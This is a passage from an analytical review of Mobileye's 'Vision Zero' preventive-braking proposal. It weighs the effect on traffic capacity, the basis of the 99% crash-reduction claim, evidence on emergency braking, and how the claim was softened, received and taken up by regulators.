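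Some evidence also comes from real roads. *Steady-Speed Traffic Capacity Analysis for Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2024) compared three cars using adaptive cruise control with human drivers at several constant speeds. The automated cars kept longer gaps, enough to reduce road capacity by 7.6%, 9.3% and 15.6%. If APB enforced the same gaps as a minimum, it would probably reduce capacity at least as much, since some drivers would stay further back than the system required.

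None of these studies tested APB itself, and their models may be wrong about how people would adapt. In a review of research on motorway traffic with automated cars that don't communicate, Aittoniemi called the practical effects on flow "not yet definite" and found that traffic models don't yet reproduce the interactions between human-driven and automated cars well enough. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which adapts RSS to air traffic, notes that the rule offers a formal assurance of safety but that its effect on traffic flow "is not guaranteed".

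### Could smoother and safer driving make up for the loss?

Longer gaps may help prevent stop-and-go waves. These form when one driver brakes, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the slowdown grows from car to car until those far behind stop. A car with more room can brake less than the one in front.

In theory, the APB formula damps disturbances in traffic. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h, exactly the safe distance apart, and the front car suddenly slows by 13 km/h. Under the mild setting, the rear car initially has to slow by only about 5 km/h to be safe again, and if the front car soon speeds up, the disturbance shrinks. With firm braking, the rear car has to slow by about 9 km/h, and with the mild-braking leader, by about 10. The damping is strongest under the mild setting, which also carries the fewest cars. A delay in the brakes would weaken the damping in all three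 settings.

*EnduRL* (2023) found a similar effect in simulations that mixed human-driven cars with automated ones trained by trial and error. Automated cars trained for safety and stability left a gap that absorbed disturbances from the traffic ahead. But the large gains in throughput came from a different version, trained for efficiency, and ranged from 29% when 5% of the cars were automated to 54% when 60% were. The study is good evidence that a cautious gap can smooth traffic, but much weaker evidence that it lets more cars through.

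Preventing crashes would also prevent the jams they cause. How much this matters depends on how much capacity the system takes away. A crash that closes a lane for one busy hour keeps about 2,000 cars from using it. The mild setting would limit the lane to 1,100 cars an hour, a loss of 900 in *every* busy hour, so it would have to prevent a closure roughly every two busy hours to make up for this. Crashes also slow the neighbouring lanes, so preventing one would save somewhat more capacity, but hardly enough. If better tuning reduced the loss to 1%, or 20 cars an hour, preventing one closure in 100 busy hours would be enough. With four busy hours each weekday, that is one closure every five weeks, which is conceivable on a stretch with many accidents.

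## Would it eliminate almost all accidents, and how was the proposal received?

The 99% estimate comes from an assumed failure rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the system would fail in one of every 100 dangerous situations, for instance because the camera misses a car or the brakes malfunction. They conclude that it would prevent about 99% of accidents. They say they considered what existing sensors can do, but they give no trial, simulation or analysis of past crashes to support the failure rate.

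"Vision Zero" claims that Stage I of its plan would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes and that Stage II would eliminate about 99% of all car accidents.

The researchers acknowledge that one failure in 100 would be far too many for a self-driving car, which has no driver to fall back on. With driver assistance, a crash normally requires the driver and the system to fail at the same time. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues calculate from German statistics that a human driver has a severe motorway accident about once in 130,000 hours. If a system prevented 99 of every 100 such accidents, the average interval would rise to 13 million hours.

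### When the driver and the system fail together

That calculation works only if the system is no more likely to fail when the driver does than at other times. But heavy rain or darkness can make a car hard for both the driver and the camera to detect.

Suppose bad conditions account for a tenth of dangerous situations but half of all crashes. If the system fails in 5.5% of dangerous situations in bad conditions and 0.5% in good ones, its overall failure rate is still 1%. But 3% of the crashes would remain, three times the 1% that Mobileye's reasoning implies.

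AEB provides some evidence for this concern. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports that AEB prevents a smaller share of crashes in bad weather and on poor road surfaces. PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The result doesn't show how much of the difference is due to poor detection and how much to poor grip, but either would make the system less dependable when drivers need it most.

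The definition of a failure also matters. A camera that loses a car for a fraction of a second may delay gentle braking only slightly, while one that never detects a stationary lorry gives no protection. Oboril and colleagues point out that 100 misses of five video frames each produce the same error rate as a single miss of 500 frames. The "Vision Zero" paper doesn't specify how long a miss must last to count as one of its failures in 100.

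### How many crashes would the system cover?

Even a very reliable system can't prevent crashes that it doesn't cover. The share of crashes that would remain is

residual crashes = (1 − c) + c × m

where c is the share of crashes that the system covers and m is the share of those that it fails to prevent. Mobileye's estimate of 99% requires c to be 1 and m to be 0.01. If c is only 0.8, about 21% of crashes remain, and nearly all of them are crashes that the system was never in a position to prevent. Reducing m to zero would lower the total by less than one percentage point.

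Stage I covers only front-to-rear crashes, which made up about a third of crashes reported to US police in 2016, according to *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018). Their share of fatal crashes is much smaller. Omega Law, a law firm and not an authoritative source, puts it at 7.17% in 2024, or 2,603 crashes, but official data suggest a similar scale. NHTSA counted 1,540 people killed that year in vehicles whose first impact was at the rear, about 4% of all road deaths. This count leaves out people who died in the vehicle behind.

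Stage II would cover more, especially at junctions. The National Safety Council's *Type of Crash* attributes about 8,400 US deaths in 2024 to angle collisions, in which one vehicle typically hits the side of another. These killed more people than any other kind of collision between motor vehicles.

Other deaths are harder to prevent. Pedestrians made up 18% of US road deaths in 2024, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. A car can slow down near pedestrians, but no system in the car can make them follow its rules. About 20% of deaths happen when a vehicle leaves the road and hits a fixed object such as a tree. IIHS links these crashes to alcohol, speeding and drivers falling asleep. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't explain how Stage II would keep a sleeping driver on the road.

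The table shows what would remain if the system failed in 1% of the cases it covered.

| Crashes covered | Measured as a share of | c | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | all crashes | 1 | 1% |
| All except those with fixed objects beside the road | US road deaths, 2024 | 0.8 | 21% |
| Front-to-rear only | US police-reported crashes, 2016 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Front-to-rear only | US fatal crashes, 2024 | 0.07 | 93% |

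These figures also assume that every car has the system and every driver leaves it on. If it were active in only 80% of cars, about 21% of front-to-rear crashes would remain even at Stage I. But the rear car's system is the one that prevents the crash, so early buyers would benefit even if other cars didn't have it.

Drivers might also respond by taking more risks. The "Vision Zero" paper assumes that the driver remains "active and responsible", but someone who trusts the car to keep its distance may look at a phone more often. If the system covers 80% of crashes, and less careful driving raises the underlying number of crashes by 10%, the crashes outside its coverage would rise from 20% to 22% of the original total. That 2-point increase is more than twice the 0.8% that the system was expected to miss.

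### How much does emergency braking already prevent?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare their estimate with a figure of 64% for existing systems. They first describe this correctly as a reduction in front-to-rear crashes *with injuries*, but a few lines later they omit the injury restriction and write that AEB eliminates roughly 64% of front-to-rear crashes.

The figure comes from Cicchino's study of General Motors cars from model years 2013 to 2015, which compared cars that had optional warning and automatic braking with the same models that had neither. Cars with both systems had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries, but only 43% fewer front-to-rear crashes overall. The 64% estimate is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 38% to 79%) because the equipped cars had only 56 injury crashes. People who paid extra for the systems may also have driven differently from those who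 didn't.

Much larger studies now put the overall effect at about half. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 US states. It compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. AEB should have little effect on how often a car is hit from behind, so those crashes give a rough measure of the cars' exposure to traffic. By this method, cars with AEB hit the vehicle in front 49% less often than cars without it.

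PARTS's later study of injuries found a similar reduction of 49.1% for all front-to-rear crashes. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 41.8% for those with a serious or fatal one. PARTS suggests that the most severe crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB may be unable to handle. Both studies recorded whether a car was built with AEB but not whether it was on when the car crashed, so the effect of an active system could be larger.

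If AEB prevents 49 of every 100 front-to-rear crashes, preventive braking would have to stop 50 of the remaining 51 to bring the total to 99%. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect this large a gain because they think AEB acts too late and only at low speeds. The point about timing is reasonable, and earlier braking might help most in the severe high-speed crashes that AEB handles less well. But the claim that AEB acts only at low speeds is too strong, because IIHS reports that it prevents crashes on real roads at speeds above 25 mph, the maximum in the IIHS test.

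Emergency braking has also improved without becoming preventive. According to PARTS, its effect rose from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. That is only about one percentage point a year, which leaves plenty of room for a different approach. But in the closest test of the underlying safety rule, Hassanin and colleagues' study of near crashes, the rule made at least 80% of them less severe. This is a weaker result than preventing 99% of crashes.

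The gap is much wider for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. PARTS found that cars with pedestrian AEB had only 8.5% fewer frontal crashes with them, which is a poor starting point for a system meant to prevent 99% of every kind of accident.

### Does gentle braking allow fewer misses?

Mobileye's best argument for a low miss rate is that APB brakes gently enough to tolerate more false alarms than AEB. A detection system that brakes only when it is almost certain will rarely brake for a car that isn't there (a false positive), but it will more often fail to brake for one that is (a false negative). AEB brakes hard, which makes false alarms dangerous, so its makers accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. APB's makers could let it brake on weaker evidence and miss fewer cars.

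With the mild settings from the earlier worked example, a one-second false alarm would slow a car by about 4.5 km/h, whereas braking at 8 m/s² for the same time would slow it by 29 km/h.

Oboril and colleagues studied how perception errors could cause severe collisions for automated cars on German motorways. They concluded that missed detections matter more than false alarms, which gives some support for tolerating more false alarms. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that caused one second of braking at 8 m/s² could lead to a severe collision only if the next car was less than 20 m, or about 0.55 seconds, behind. But in Bosch's drone recordings, about one car in twelve came closer than 0.6 seconds at some point. Gentler braking would make these situations less dangerous.

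The argument is sound but limited. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't show how many misses a system would avoid by acting on weaker evidence. Doing so helps when the camera has detected something that the system can't confidently identify, but not when the camera hasn't detected the car at all.

Sensor range could also be a problem. In the General Motors cars that Cicchino studied, the camera-only warning system detected vehicles up to 60 m away, and the systems with radar about 110 m. At 108 km/h under the mild settings, APB would have to start braking 93 m behind a car travelling at the same speed and 149 m before a stationary one. The radar systems had enough range for only the first case, and the camera-only system for neither. Newer sensors may have a longer range, but the claim that carmakers could simply adapt their AEB hardware depends on that or on firmer braking.

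The trade-off between false alarms and misses may also have become less severe since 2018. Mobileye reports in *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) that its AEB produced very few of either in roughly 200,000 hours of real driving, but it doesn't publish the rates. If this is accurate, APB has less of an advantage over current AEB than it had over 2018 systems.

Drivers who usually follow closely may also dislike braking that is correct under the system's rules. Better detection wouldn't change this, because they would disagree that the gap was too short even though the camera had measured it correctly.

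Lane-keeping assistance is a useful comparison because it also intervenes during ordinary driving. PARTS cites earlier research showing that drivers use it less than the other features PARTS studied, and says this probably reduces its measured benefit. Cars with lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance had only about 5% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Low use is unlikely to be the only reason the reduction was so small, but it shows why drivers need to be willing to keep using a system they can switch off.

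### From a guarantee to an estimate

Mobileye made its strongest claim in the first version of the paper, dated 9 December 2018. It used the phrase "Provable Method" in the title and wrote that a 99% reduction in front-to-rear crashes could be guaranteed.

Mobileye's chief executive was more cautious when he presented the idea to the public a month later at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. In *Using Autonomous Vehicle Technology to Make Roads Safer Today*, Shashua (2019) wrote that APB with a front camera could eliminate a "substantial proportion" of front-to-rear crashes caused by bad driving decisions. He wrote that Mobileye could "hope to eliminate nearly all collisions of this nature" only with surround cameras and a map.

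The paper's second version, dated 17 January 2019, has a title that is a question about whether accidents can be eliminated, and the 99% for front-to-rear crashes is now an estimate. This is a real improvement. Mathematics can show that, under the conditions discussed earlier, a car that measures the gap correctly and brakes as planned will not hit the car ahead, but how often the camera will miss a car has to be measured.

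The revision didn't remove all the overstatement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still promise to prove that, if all cars comply, collision rates "will drop considerably below current AEB rates". They also still say "it can be shown" that a 1% failure rate would eliminate roughly 99% of car accidents, but they don't show it.

In May 2017, Globes' *Mobileye chairman* (2017) reported Shashua's view that expecting zero accidents from self-driving cars "isn't realistic", but that society would accept a death rate two to three orders of magnitude lower than with human drivers. The 99% reduction that "Vision Zero" promised from driver assistance is two orders of magnitude, roughly the minimum Shashua had considered acceptable for full automation.

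### Press, citations and the attack on "road diets"

The launch attracted little scrutiny. VentureBeat (2019) called Shashua's statements "bold claims" but added that Mobileye had experience in the field. It also said APB had "slipped through the cracks" among the company's other announcements. Baumer (2019), in *Mobileye Sketches Autonomous Vehicle Future at CES 2019*, listed APB with the company's new partnerships and quoted Shashua without assessing the proposal.

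Mobileye became more combative that April. In *Digitizing the Social Contract for Safer Roads* (Dagan, 2019), the company's head of products and strategy argued that drivers fill gaps in the traffic rules with an unwritten "social contract", which includes keeping a safe distance and giving way when someone else insists. Cities could close the gaps with more traffic lights and solid lane markings, but that would impede traffic. Dagan wanted cars to enforce the contract instead, and hoped regulators would eventually make it binding.

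Dagan contrasted this with "road diets", a term that usually means removing traffic lanes but that he applied to speed limits, speed bumps and physical barriers. He wrote that society was "paying a high price in efficiency with questionable outcomes", but offered no data on the lost efficiency or the outcomes. Sweden uses such measures widely, and its road deaths have fallen steeply since 2000. Safer cars and other changes contributed to that fall, so it doesn't prove that the road measures worked, but it makes a sweeping dismissal of them hard to defend.

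Two research papers that cite "Vision Zero" make little use of its main proposal, and neither tests whether APB would prevent crashes. One is Koopman and colleagues' analysis of the older formula. The other is by Oboril and colleagues, three of whom worked at Mobileye. Its opening paragraph cites "Vision Zero" for the hope that automated vehicles will improve road safety, although "Vision Zero" is about cars with human drivers.

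### Did anyone build it?

Shashua said in January 2019 that Mobileye was "proposing" APB. In April, Dagan wrote that the company had "designed" a Vision Zero driver-assistance system for the mass market, with surround cameras and map data. Neither gave a launch date or named a carmaker that had ordered it. Mobileye's January 2025 description of its braking technology promoted AEB, citing the 49% reduction that PARTS had found, and didn't mention APB. These publications contain no evidence that Mobileye or a carmaker ever sold the system, though a carmaker could offer similar gentle braking under another name.

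Regulators have also concentrated on automatic emergency braking. NHTSA has finalised a rule requiring it on new cars and light trucks in the United States from September 2029. According to Mobileye, the systems must prevent collisions at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians by day and night. The rule addresses the weakness at high speed that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticised, but it doesn't require cars to keep a safe distance beforehand.

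The European Union has required all new cars to have AEB and intelligent speed assistance since July 2024. Speed assistance warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or helps them slow down, though they can override it. Like APB, it works inside the car, but it helps enforce the speed limits that Mobileye hoped to make less necessary.
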